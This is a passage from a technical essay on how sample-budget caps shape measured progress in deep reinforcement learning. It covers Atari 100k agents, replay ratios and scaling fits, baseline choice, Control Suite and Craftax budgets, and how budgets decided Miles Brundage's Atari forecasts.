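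The size of the reduction in samples is somewhat uncertain. Elsewhere the same paper describes BBF as matching in two hours of play what DQN achieved in 256, out of DQN's full budget of 926 hours. That is a 128-fold reduction, which means the samples needed halved every 14 months. A version of BBF that makes only two updates per step passed DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, a reduction of at least 250-fold. A halving time anywhere from 11 to 14 months seems defensible.

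That version also kept improving with more training, and after 1 million steps it matched the score Rainbow had reached after 20 million. Counting from Rainbow's publication in October 2017, the samples needed to reach this higher target halved every 15 or 16 months, a somewhat slower decline than for the lower target.

### Was EfficientZero ahead of the trend?

Soon after EfficientZero appeared, Dorner commented in an online discussion that it didn't look wildly off the trend in sample efficiency. Dorner thought it was somewhat more progress than expected for that year, and that its results came from a subset of easier games. Dorner posted a plot of each year's best agents with the comment.

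Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, objected that the plot mixed agents designed to be sample-efficient with agents that were not. For example, it included both ordinary Rainbow and data-efficient Rainbow, which are nearly the same algorithm with different settings. Their order of publication was partly an accident. If someone had published the efficient settings first, and someone else had later let the agent run for as long as possible, the same two results would have suggested a different history. Branwen also noted that the plot left out several agents made for small budgets, including DrQ, and expected EfficientZero to look closer to the trend if the plot included only such agents.

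Dorner agreed that trends over time are awkward when the early researchers weren't trying to save samples, and suggested that a separate analysis of Atari 100k might be useful. The original study hadn't attempted one because interest in sample efficiency had only picked up in late 2019, so the history was too short to fit a trend. The study made its omissions mostly to keep results comparable while researchers were moving from the full set of games to the smaller one.

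The Atari 100k records now allow that analysis, since every agent in the series was built or retuned for a small budget. SPR came 16 months after SimPLe and 16 months before EfficientZero. The median score doubled every 10.5 months before SPR and every 11.5 months after, so EfficientZero was on trend by this measure, as Branwen expected. It was well ahead of trend on the mean score, which doubled every 24 months before SPR and every 11 months after. But Breakout alone accounted for over two-fifths of the mean's rise from SPR to EfficientZero, because SPR scored 53% on that game and EfficientZero scored 1,432%.

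## Do gains under a low cap come from better algorithms?

Gains under a low cap come only partly from better algorithms. A cap on samples doesn't limit computation, and in 2019 and 2020 researchers retuned a 2017 agent to be more than ten times as sample-efficient, largely by having it learn more often from the same experience. Dating that gain to 2017 raises the early doubling time under the 100,000-step cap from 11 months to about 19. But retuning can't explain the later records, because EfficientZero and BBF scored four to five times as high as the best retuned older agents.

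### Learning more from the same 100,000 steps

DQN and Rainbow make one learning update every four environment steps, a replay ratio of 1/4, and each update uses 32 samples drawn from memory. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to 25,000 updates and 800,000 draws, so the agent uses each sample about eight times. With a higher ratio it uses each sample more often without taking another step in the game:

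| Agent | Replay ratio | Updates in 100,000 steps | Average uses of each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, usual settings | 1/4 | 25,000 | 8 |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 1 | 100,000 | 32 |
| OTRainbow | 8 | 800,000 | 256 |

(These figures ignore the opening period, when the agent only collects samples. Ordinary Rainbow waits 20,000 steps before its first update, which is nothing in a run of 50 million steps but a fifth of a run of 100,000.)

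Reusing samples helps because an agent needs many updates to learn which early moves lead to a reward. When it scores its first point, the next update changes its estimates only for the moves just before the point. Estimates for earlier moves improve over many further updates, as each one is adjusted using the estimates that follow it, and none of those updates needs new play. However, an agent can overfit a small set of samples, and reuse provides no information about parts of the game it has never reached.

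### Retuning Rainbow

Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe, which trains in a learned simulation of the game, was far ahead of Rainbow at 100,000 steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides found this surprising in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). A memory of real samples already works like a perfect model of the situations it contains. They argued that a learned model starting from those same situations can add errors but probably shouldn't improve learning. In a small maze, they found that extra updates helped an agent replaying stored samples about as much as an agent using a learned model.

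They then changed Rainbow's settings to suit a short run. Their data-efficient Rainbow has a smaller network and a somewhat higher learning rate, and it starts learning after 1,600 steps and then updates at every step. It adds up 20 steps of actual reward, instead of three, before relying on the network's estimate of the rest. This version matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps and was roughly 25% ahead at 100,000. It drew 3.2 million samples from memory, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated steps, which also take much more computation to produce.

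When van Hasselt and colleagues tested two changes separately, going back to one update every four steps hurt performance more than shortening the 20 steps of reward to five. They also kept one update every four steps but made each update four times as large, so the agent drew just as many samples from memory as it did with more frequent updates. This did significantly worse than updating more often, so the number of separate updates matters as well as the amount of data replayed.

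In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak trained Rainbow with up to eight updates per environment step, 32 times its usual ratio of one update every four steps. SimPLe takes at least 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, equivalent to a replay ratio of about 31.5 in DQN's terms. Kielak argued that it was unfair to give a new method so much extra training and leave the older one at its usual ratio.

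The resulting agent, OTRainbow (for "overtrained"), had a median score of 20.4% at 100,000 steps, against 10.2% for SimPLe. (SimPLe's median in the record series is 14.4%. The figures differ because Kielak used different SimPLe scores and human baselines.) Each agent outscored the other on 13 of the 26 games. OTRainbow trained within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kaiser and colleagues had also tuned a version of Rainbow for their comparison, using settings they did not publish. Its median was 2.3%.

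Ordinary Rainbow's median score across games is 12–15% after 1 million steps and 63–75% after 2 million. It passes OTRainbow's 20.4% somewhere between those points, so it needs 10 to 20 times as many steps as OTRainbow. Dorner also puts the gain from retuning at more than tenfold.

OTRainbow makes 32 times as many updates per step as ordinary Rainbow but needs only a tenth to a twentieth as many steps to reach the same score, so it makes only about 1.6 to 3.2 times as many updates in total. That extra computation is well worth it when samples are hard to collect.

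Reusing samples is still less effective than collecting new ones. After 500,000 steps and up to 4 million updates, OTRainbow had a median score of 32.9%. Ordinary Rainbow scored about twice as high after 2 million steps with only 500,000 updates.

Kielak concluded that most recent methods improved performance only because they trained more on each sample, but the experiments can't establish that. OTRainbow's result means that a simpler agent can match SimPLe, but SimPLe's score might still depend on its learned model. The results of a second comparison are also more mixed. Episodic Backward Update, which trains on whole episodes from the end backwards, beat standard DQN on 20 of 25 games after 2.5 million steps. It still beat DQN on 14 games when DQN made four times its usual number of updates. The extra updates improved DQN on only 16 of the 25.

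### When did the gain happen?

In a record series, the retuned versions of Rainbow count as progress in 2019 and 2020, although the agent dates from October 2017. Dorner took them as a sign more of renewed interest in small budgets than of new ideas.

Moving data-efficient Rainbow's median of 18.9% back to October 2017 changes the trend considerably. From there to EfficientZero's 109% in November 2021 is 2.5 doublings in 49 months:

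$$49 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (109/18.9)} \approx 19 \text{ months}$$

Starting from SimPLe in March 2019, the doubling time under the low cap is 11 months. A doubling time of 19 months is only slightly shorter than the 21 to 23 months the median took to double under the cap of 200 million frames. Much of the apparent difference between the two caps may therefore exist because researchers ignored small budgets until 2019.

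The right date depends on the question. The record series correctly shows what was available, since someone choosing an agent in 2018 could not have used unpublished settings. The earlier date is better for estimating how quickly new algorithms raise scores, because the algorithm already existed then.

Whether gains come from better algorithms or from tuning matters most when extrapolating progress. Dorner warns that tuning brings diminishing returns and that good settings often don't transfer to new tasks, so progress could slow sharply if much of it came from tuning. This is less of a concern for the 11-month doubling time for sample efficiency at DQN's score, because that estimate uses results on all 57 games, where the record last improved in 2018.

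Rainbow also continued to improve at larger budgets. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, Schmidt and Schmied (2021) came close to the original agent's median score with 20 times less data, training for 7.5 hours on one graphics processor. A 20-fold reduction in 49 months means that the number of samples needed halved about every 11 months, using only modified versions of a single agent.

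### Trading computation for samples

In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues measured how the number of samples needed for a fixed score depends on the replay ratio. They used simulated control tasks, such as making a four-legged body walk, and adjusted the learning rate and the number of samples per update to suit each ratio. The number of samples followed this curve:

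$$\text{samples} = D_{\min}\left[1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}\right]$$

Here σ is the replay ratio and *D*min is the number of samples the agent would need even with unlimited updates. The constant *c* is the replay ratio at which the agent needs twice that many samples, and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. On four tasks from OpenAI Gym, *c* is 4.02 and α is 0.69. On the DeepMind Control Suite, with a newer agent that has a larger network, *c* is 0.45 and α is 0.74.

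The table gives the samples and computation that these fits imply, relative to one update per step:

| Updates per step | Gym: samples | Gym: computation | Control Suite: samples | Control Suite: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.2 | 86% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.4 | 77% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 45% | 1.8 | 72% | 2.2 |
| No limit | 28% | no limit | 64% | no limit |

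Computation rises much more slowly than the number of updates. This is partly because the agent needs fewer steps and partly because smaller updates work better at high replay ratios, where large updates make the agent overfit the data in its memory.

On the Control Suite, extending the fitted curve implies that even unlimited updates per step would save only about a third of the samples. The exact limit is uncertain, but the savings are clearly shrinking by eight updates per step. Rainbow's tenfold gain was much larger, presumably because its usual settings used samples very inefficiently in a short run. Once an agent already makes several updates per step, adding more brings little further progress.

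A larger network is another way to spend computation. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied the network's width from 256 to 4,096 units along with the replay ratio, again on simulated control. They fitted the samples needed as

$$\text{samples} = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *N* is the size of the network and *a*, *b*, α and β are constants fitted to the task. More updates and a larger network each reduce the samples needed, and neither can replace the other completely. With the same computation, putting all the increase into updates took 26% more data on average than the best mixture, and putting it all into network size took 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a larger network and a mild increase in the replay ratio.

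Fu and colleagues trace part of the advantage of large networks to the training targets. An agent learns from its own estimates of future reward, and in a small network, changing the estimate for one situation tends to disturb the estimates for others. Fitting these poor targets more precisely can make predictions worse on samples held back from training. To check this, they trained an additional network that only copied the main network's targets. Enlarging the additional network helped a little, but much less than enlarging the main one.

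On Atari, however, a larger network alone can lower scores. Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network fivefold, which took 14 times the GPU time and lowered the interquartile mean from 84% to 72%. Their group of five ordinary BBF networks had nearly as many parameters (about 195 million, against 210 million for the widened network) but did better than plain BBF. So with the number of steps fixed, whether extra computation helps depends on the algorithm.

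It's misleading to divide gains under the cap neatly into computation and algorithms. BBF and OTRainbow both make eight updates per step, yet BBF's median is 91.7% and OTRainbow's is 20.4%. BBF's updates take more computation because its network is much larger, but that network only works because of the resets and other changes introduced with it. EfficientZero gives clearer evidence of an algorithmic gain, because removing its prediction of the next screen lowers its median by more than two-thirds, far more than the saved computation could plausibly explain.

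EfficientZero's success also fits a prediction by van Hasselt and colleagues, who expected learned models to be more useful for planning the agent's next action than for generating extra training samples. EfficientZero uses its model to search ahead before it acts.

### Did researchers compare against the wrong agents?

Even an accurate percentage gain can mislead if the older agent in the comparison is weak. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that this happened repeatedly on Atari 100k. Researchers compared new agents with versions of Rainbow because Rainbow had done so well at 200 million frames. They assumed that an agent strong with many samples would also be strong with few, and left out simpler agents such as the 2015 dueling network.

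Korkmaz trained seven older agents for 100,000 steps on each of the 26 games:

| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% | 2.7% |
| Dueling network | 23.0% | 29.2% | 7.6% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% | 2.7% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% | 1.9% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |

QR-DQN and IQN are successors to C51 that predict the range of possible rewards more flexibly. All three do better than the dueling network at 200 million frames, though C51 only slightly. At 100,000 steps, the dueling network's median is more than twice C51's and more than four times IQN's.

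The main example is DrQ, a 2020 agent that shifts images to vary its training data. Its developers built it on a dueling network but did not compare it with that network without the image shifts. Their paper reported a median score 82% higher than data-efficient Rainbow's and 35% higher than OTRainbow's. Korkmaz puts the gain over the dueling network alone at 11%. If that is right, most of the apparent benefit of shifting images came from the underlying agent.

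The size of the remaining gain depends on which DrQ score is used. DrQ's median in the record series is 26.8%, which is 16% above the dueling network's. Korkmaz also finds that the dueling network beats a later re-run of DrQ by 15%, which implies a DrQ median of about 20%. But one of the two DrQ configurations in Agarwal and colleagues' re-runs had a median of 31.3%. That is 66% above data-efficient Rainbow's median in the same re-runs and 36% above the dueling network's, so using the dueling network as the baseline cuts DrQ's lead roughly in half but doesn't remove it.

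The dueling result pushes the start of the trend back further. If its 23.0% is counted as a score from November 2015, the doubling time up to EfficientZero is 32 months, compared with 19 months starting from Rainbow and 11 from SimPLe. This is an extreme version of the argument, because Korkmaz used settings from DrQ, which dates from 2020. Still, it suggests that researchers could have had a reasonably good agent for small budgets years before anyone looked for one.

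### A theorem about small and large models

Korkmaz attributes the reversal to the agents' capacity, which is how complicated a set of estimates they can represent. An agent with less capacity has less to learn, so it becomes useful after fewer samples, but one with more capacity eventually makes fewer errors.

The theorem makes this precise for agents that estimate future reward as a weighted sum of *d* features of the situation. It measures regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with perfect play. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, for the hardest problems of this kind, the lowest achievable regret over *K* episodes grows roughly as

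$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode. The first term is the cost of learning *d* weights. The other is the cost of errors that no choice of weights can remove, and *I* measures the size of those errors.

Suppose a small model has 25 features and *I* = 0.1, while a large one has 100 features and *I* = 0.01. After 10,000 episodes, the small model's regret is 2,500 + 5,000 = 7,500, and the large model's is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. After a million episodes, the totals are 525,000 and 200,000. The large model has lower regret from about 35,000 episodes onward because its permanent errors are smaller, and regret from those errors grows in proportion to *K*, while regret from learning the weights grows only with the square root of *K*.

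Korkmaz proves that such reversals can occur for suitable choices of *d* and *I*, and in simulations with various values, the order of the models reverses completely between small and large numbers of episodes. A result at 200 million frames therefore doesn't guarantee any particular ranking at 100,000 steps. The theorem doesn't show that this mechanism operates on Atari, where the agents use deep networks and researchers compare scores after training, not reward lost during training.

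C51 predicts how likely each of 51 possible levels of reward is, whereas DQN predicts only the average. Learning a distribution over *k* levels to within an error of ε takes on the order of *k*/ε² samples. When two actions are nearly equally good, even a small error can make the agent prefer the worse one. C51's successors QR-DQN and IQN also have to learn where the levels lie, which can take even more samples.

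### Does capacity explain the results?

The ordering of C51, QR-DQN and IQN by median fits this explanation. The rest of the table mostly doesn't.

DQN has the lowest median of the seven agents, even though it predicts only a single number for each action, which should help when samples are few. Double DQN, which is equally simple, is about level with C51, at 9.2% against 9.4%. The dueling network outperforms the other simple agents as clearly as it does the complicated ones, so something in its design besides low capacity seems to help. It estimates a state's value separately, so a sample of one action can improve its estimates for all of them, which would be especially useful when samples are scarce.

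The dueling network also loses its lead in the mean. C51 averages 31.1% and the dueling network 29.2%, a difference smaller than its standard error, and Double DQN averages slightly more than both. The dueling network is clearly best at the 20th percentile, so it seems to learn something on more games, while the others do well on a few.

The choice of settings is another problem. To keep the comparison equal, Korkmaz gave every agent DrQ's settings, which DrQ's developers had chosen for an agent with a dueling network. Data-efficient Rainbow predicts 51 levels of reward, like C51, and with its own settings it reached 18.9% in the re-runs, twice C51's median in Korkmaz's comparison. It also contains a dueling network, so its result can't settle the question, but it shows that predicting a distribution doesn't necessarily make an agent perform badly at 100,000 steps. A better test would tune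 each agent separately for the small budget.

Larger networks have also done well with few samples elsewhere. Fu and colleagues found that larger networks needed less data to reach a fixed score on simulated control tasks, and BBF beat every agent in the table with a far larger network than any of them had. The evidence supports the claims that rankings can change with the budget and that researchers should compare a new agent with the one they built it on, but not a general rule that small models do better when samples are scarce.

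### Choosing games by early results

The choice of games may also have favoured particular methods. According to Korkmaz, the 26 games of Atari 100k are ones on which SimPLe or Rainbow did relatively well in the original study. The benchmark therefore does not measure gains on the excluded games, such as those that better exploration might bring.

This selection probably affects the trend in the opposite direction from retuning. If games were included partly because SimPLe scored well on them, SimPLe's average will be higher than it would be on games picked at random. Later agents did not influence the choice, so they benefit less. The record series then starts too high, and later progress looks somewhat slower than it was. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it applies only to comparisons with the agents that shaped the set.

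### What an agent learned before the count began

The cap counts only the steps an agent takes in the game during its own training run. An agent could therefore report 100,000 steps even if its network had already gained a great deal of useful experience from other games, recordings of people playing or ordinary photographs.

Kielak describes an early case from 2018, in which Holland, Talvitie and Bowling tested three agents that practised in a model of the game. One had a perfect model, one had a model trained in advance on expert play, and one learned its model as it went along. All three used data more efficiently than Rainbow on five of six games. Kielak used only the third agent in later comparisons, because the other two started with information that ordinary agents lacked.

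RISE, the memory method that raised BTR's interquartile mean by 35.6% at the higher cap of 200 million frames, shows how a capped score can include help from data the cap doesn't count. The 200 million frames exclude any images that RISE's ready-made network had already learned from. The 35.6% is not an estimate of what that earlier training contributes, because some of the gain, perhaps most of it, comes from the memory itself.

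Whether that data should count depends on what the cap is for. Someone training a robot may have plenty of video but very little time on the machine, and can reasonably count only the machine time. Dorner expects training on large related datasets to be one way to make real-world learning practical. But when the goal is to compare learning algorithms, the earlier data should count, because two agents with the same 100,000 steps and different earlier training have not had the same amount of data. If agents on Atari 100k began to rely on such training, the record score could rise quickly without any improvement in how they learn from new samples.

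## Does the cap matter in the same way outside Atari?

Outside Atari, a cap can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how far agents are from the maximum score. In the survival game Craftax-Classic, an algorithm from 2017 collects about 90% of the possible reward in 1 billion steps, while the best agent of May 2026 collects 72.5% in 1 million steps. In simulated robot control, agents already come close to the maximum on many tasks within the usual caps, so progress mainly means needing fewer samples. Dorner found that sample efficiency on control tasks doubled every 4 to 24 months, but compared capped and uncapped rates only for Atari.

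### Simulated robots, from state and from pixels

In simulated control, the agent moves the joints of a simulated body, usually to make it walk or run. The body has one leg in Hopper, two in HalfCheetah and four in Ant. An agent that learns from state receives the body's exact position and movement, while one that learns from pixels also has to work these out from images.

Dorner measured how many samples agents needed to reach fixed scores on five tasks where they observe the state and four where they observe pixels. The state tasks come from OpenAI Gym, where each task has its own scoring scale. The pixel tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which scores every task from 0 to 1,000.

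| Task, from state | Lower target | Doubling time | Higher target | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 24 | 3,000 | 8 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 16.4 | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,000 | 14.6 | 3,000 | 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 | 8.8 | 6,000 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid | 2,000 | 6.5 | 6,000 | 4.8 |

| Task, from pixels | Target 400 | Target 600 | Target 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
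| Cheetah Run | 3.7 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Finger Spin | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Outside Atari, the doubling time for sample efficiency averages 11 months for agents that learn from state and 5 months for agents that learn from pixels. The 11-month average is the same as the doubling time for reaching DQN's score on Atari.

The pixel figures are less reliable because the Control Suite dates only from 2018, so they cover less than three years. Agents also needed far more samples to learn from pixels than from state, so helping them extract the state from images was an obvious way to greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Some agents learned to compress and reconstruct images, some learned to predict how the compressed description would change, and CURL and DrQ used altered copies of images, as they did on Atari. These gains should run out as pixel agents approach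 the efficiency of state agents.

### Why the target changes the rate

On all five state tasks, sample efficiency grew faster for the higher target. The pattern on Atari was roughly the opposite. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months for DQN's score and every 18 months for C51's, which is the higher target, although the C51 figure depends on a single improvement.

The shape of the learning curve probably explains much of the difference on Hopper. Even an old agent reaches a low score fairly soon, so newer agents can save few steps. The first agent to reach a high score often does so late in training, when its curve is nearly flat, so a slightly better agent can reach that score much sooner. Suppose an old agent reaches 1,000 points after 100,000 steps and 3,000 points after 1 million, while a new one takes 70,000 and 250,000 steps. Sample efficiency has risen 1.4-fold at the lower score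 and fourfold at the higher one.

The starting date matters too, since each series begins with the first agent to reach the target. On Cheetah Run, the earliest pixel agent, D4PG, finished at 524 points, so it starts the series for 400 points but is not in the series for 600, which starts later with a better agent. This is probably why the doubling time rises from 3.7 months to 8.5.

Missing data may also make some of the trends for low targets look slower than they were. For the 2,000-point target on HalfCheetah, Dorner left out several agents that might have set records, because their published plots were too coarse early in training to show when they reached that score.

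Recent results suggest that the faster Hopper trend didn't last. Liu and colleagues list two strong agents that average 2,699 and 2,853 points after 1 million steps. If the number of samples needed to reach 3,000 points had kept halving every 8 months from August 2020, it would have fallen more than 400-fold by June 2026. Even if the best agent of 2020 had needed a million steps, an agent would now need only about 2,300, or two or three full-length attempts at the task. Hopper has changed since Dorner's study, and an agent with a lower average final score may have reached 3,000 points earlier in training, but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap.

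### Learning to walk from a single sample

In a more extreme example, Dorner finds that if the trend for 400 points on Walker Walk continued, an agent would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years. The number of samples needed halves every 4.5 months, so it would halve about 17 times in that period, falling from 130,000 to one. An episode on the Control Suite lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent would have to learn to walk from a thousandth of an episode.

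The predicted date is February 2027, counting from August 2020, when Dorner's data end. In 2026, researchers were still allowing agents 200,000 steps on the suite's easy tasks, which would be unnecessary if one or two steps were enough.

The number of samples an agent needs can't keep halving forever, because the agent has to try some movements and observe their effects before it can tell which ones work. The trend must therefore flatten, and it will do so sooner on tasks that already take few samples. Atari has further to go, since at 11 months per halving it would take about 21 years to get from the 7 million frames Rainbow needed to match DQN down to one frame.

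### Which caps do researchers use on the Control Suite now?

Researchers have not settled on a single cap. Liu and colleagues allow 500,000 steps per task from both state and pixels, which equals 1 million simulator frames because their agent holds each action for two frames. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, allow 500,000 steps from state and 1 million from pixels. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) uses 200,000 steps for 21 easy tasks and 1 million for seven hard ones. It also compares agents over only the first half of each budget, specifically to highlight its own agent's early lead. A cap chosen for that reason can easily make an advance look larger than it would at the full budget.

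Even within one comparison, the cap may differ between agents. *FlashSAC* (2026) allows every method 1 million steps except proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gets 4 million. PPO, a widely used algorithm from 2017, discards its samples after a few updates. Almost all of the sample-efficiency gains Dorner found in both Atari and control came from agents that can keep reusing old samples.

Raising these caps would do little to improve scores on the typical task. Liu and colleagues' agent, NASDAQ, has a median score of 927 out of 1,000 over 28 tasks learned from state, so a perfect agent's median would be only 8% higher. Its median from pixels is 836. The means are lower, at 805 from state and 606 from pixels, because a few tasks remain hard. A leading earlier agent scores 300 from state on one of these, making a simulated dog run. *V-Simba* (2026) drops the easy tasks, which leaves more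 room for improvement but means its averages can't be compared with those for the full suite.

A doubling time for scores therefore makes little sense on the Control Suite, since a median of 927 can't double. Gym scores have no fixed maximum, but they also rise slowly. After 1 million steps, NASDAQ's mean over five Gym tasks is 1.79 times that of a deepened version of TD3, an agent from February 2018, and its median is 1.26 times as high. If the deepened version also dated from 2018, the mean would have a doubling time of about 10 years and the median about 25. Those times are probably somewhat too long, because the deepened version is newer and presumably stronger than the original. On Atari, the best median at 200 million frames doubled every 21 to 23 months.

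### Crafter with a million steps and with a billion

Caps on other games vary widely. The Procgen contest allowed 8 million steps, the Minecraft contest MineRL set its own limit, and The NetHack Learning Environment suggested 1 billion. Crafter and its faster successors are especially useful here because researchers have run them with very small and very large budgets.

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, from simple ones such as collecting wood to mining a diamond, and each episode takes place on a new map. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), Danijar Hafner set the budget at 1 million steps.

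Researchers report two measures. The return is the reward an agent collects per episode, as a percentage of the maximum. The score is the geometric mean of the agent's success rates on the achievements, so a low rate on any one of them reduces it sharply. With two achievements at 100% and 1%, the ordinary mean is 50.5% and the geometric mean is 10%. The success rates cover every training episode within the budget, so early failures still lower the score of an agent that learns late.

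In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) objected that the small budget had turned Crafter into a test of sample efficiency, when it was also meant to test exploration and long-term reasoning. They rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster, named the new version Craftax-Classic, and trained PPO on it for 1 billion steps.

Other researchers kept the cap of 1 million. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first agent to exceed the human return of 65.0%. The agent learns to predict the next image piece by piece and practises in the predicted game. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) improved those predictions with ITC, a method that either copies each piece of the next image from the previous image or generates a new one. This makes creatures less likely to vanish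 or multiply.

| Agent | Steps | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 53.2% | 14.5% |
| Dedieu and colleagues' agent, as rerun by Kim and colleagues | 500,000 | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| The same agent | 1 million | 68.6% | 27.2% |
| ITC | 500,000 | 63.1% | 20.1% |
| ITC | 1 million | 72.5% | 35.6% |
| PPO | 1 billion | about 90% | |

Doubling the budget raises ITC's return by 15%, close to the 9% to 21% gain per doubling on Atari, but it raises the score by 77%. The rarer achievements count for more in the score, and agents tend to learn them later.

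The cap also changes how large the advance looks. ITC's return is 8.8 percentage points above the earlier agent's after 500,000 steps, but 3.9 points above after 1 million. Most of the 3.9 points came from a better way of encoding where and when each piece of an image appears. Adding the copying step raised the return by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

ITC's return is higher than the human experts' 65.0%, but its score of 35.6% is well below their 50.5%. It collects more reward overall but still misses some achievements that the experts manage much more often.

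With a thousand times as many steps, PPO, a 2017 algorithm, reached 90%, well ahead of what nearly nine years of later work achieved under the low cap. It also finished much sooner, running its billion steps in 51 minutes on one graphics card, while ITC took 48 hours to run its million on another. Saving samples in this way is therefore not worth the extra computing time in a fast simulator, though it is on a physical robot.

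### Can anyone compare the two rates outside Atari?

Dorner reports capped and uncapped rates only for Atari. The studies of Craftax-Classic compare agents without fitting trends over time, but their results allow a rough estimate of the capped rate. From DreamerV3 in January 2023 to ITC in May 2026, the return at 1 million steps grew by a factor of 1.36, a doubling time of about 90 months. The score grew by a factor of 2.46, a doubling time of about 31 months. Using score instead of return roughly triples the estimated rate for the same two agents and the same cap.

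An uncapped rate of progress would mean little on this game. PPO already reaches 90% of the maximum return, so its return can rise by only another ninth. The jump to 90% came from a faster simulator and a bigger sample budget, without a new learning algorithm.

More steps haven't closed the remaining gap, either. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) trained PPO on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, and improvement began to slow at around 10 billion. At that point, the agent mined a diamond in 35% of episodes, and 69% of episodes ended with it walking into lava.

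The agent walks into lava because of how the reward is defined. It loses 0.1 points for each unit of health it loses, but lava ends the episode without a penalty. Once the agent has collected most of the achievements and is short of food, water or energy, it can expect to lose more reward by continuing than by stopping. When Naderi and colleagues subtracted 2 points for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava, which it had not done after billions of extra steps under the old reward. It also became significantly better at the two hardest achievements, mining a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

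### Craftax, where a billion steps are not enough

Because PPO had nearly solved Craftax-Classic, Matthews and colleagues also built a much harder game, Craftax, with nine floors and 65 achievements. They proposed two challenges, with budgets of 1 million and 1 billion steps. At a human player's pace of about five steps per second, the smaller budget is a little over two days of continuous play and the larger is more than six years.

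Five agents were tested at budgets of 1 million and 1 billion steps. After 1 million steps, all five performed about equally well and had learned only very basic achievements. After 1 billion, a version of PPO with memory was clearly ahead, largely because it entered the first dungeon much more often and found more valuable achievements there. A 1-million-step cap would therefore have hidden most of the benefit of memory.

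The higher cap also revealed a decline in one skill. The version with memory got worse at defeating zombies as training went on, because it spent more time underground and zombies live only on the surface.

Yet even with 1 billion steps, none of the agents made progress on the two hardest groups of achievements. Training the version with memory for 10 billion steps barely helped. One of the game's developers, who knew the rules well and could pause before every move, completed all 65 achievements after about five hours of play.

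Newer agents score only slightly higher under the low cap. After 1 million steps, ITC collects 7.09% of the possible reward, compared with 5.44% for the agent it builds on. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that no agent trained on Craftax has gone deeper than the fourth of the nine floors.

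## How have sample budgets decided whether forecasts came true?

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, marked three of his Atari forecasts as true, but all three would probably have failed if agents had kept to the sample budgets of 2016. Counting them as false takes his overall accuracy from slightly better than always answering 50% to clearly worse. Later forecasters often wrote a budget into the question. Several of those questions are still hard to settle because they don't specify, for example, which games count or how well a novice plays.

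### A best median of 300 to 500%

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best median and mean scores so far and extended each series both linearly and exponentially. A month later he predicted that the best median would be around 190% to 250% by the end of the year. He later judged this about right, since two new DeepMind papers fell near the bottom and top of the range. Even this success depended on a condition he had not stated, whether an agent could have its own settings for each game. His 2018 review put the best median of 2016 at about 250% with such settings and about 150% without them, which is below the predicted range.

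In January 2017 Brundage thought the median was probably growing exponentially and made a new set of forecasts, including these:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | What happened | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median between 300% and 500% | 80% | Ape-X reached 434% | True |
| Best median between 400% and 500% | 60% | Ape-X reached 434% | True |
| Best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Some means passed 1,500% | True |
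| An agent matches A3C's score with 5% of A3C's data | 70% | Rainbow probably did | True |
| An agent passes 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No agent did so reliably | False |

Ape-X settled both median forecasts, using more than a hundred times DQN's sample budget. Among agents with resources similar to those of 2016, Rainbow scored highest, at 223% (some later papers list 231%). Brundage thought Rainbow might have reached 300% with a longer run or a few more improvements. Reaching 300% through a longer run alone would have taken about four times Rainbow's budget, or nearly 800 million frames, if its score had grown with extra frames at the rate MuZero's did.

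Brundage had asked Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Arcade Learning Environment, to help judge the results. Bellemare accepted Ape-X's score as the best available. But he thought that comparing such agents with earlier ones, which used far less computing power, was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology. He believed that with equal computing power, the forecasts of median and mean scores had all failed, although he saw significant progress on both measures.

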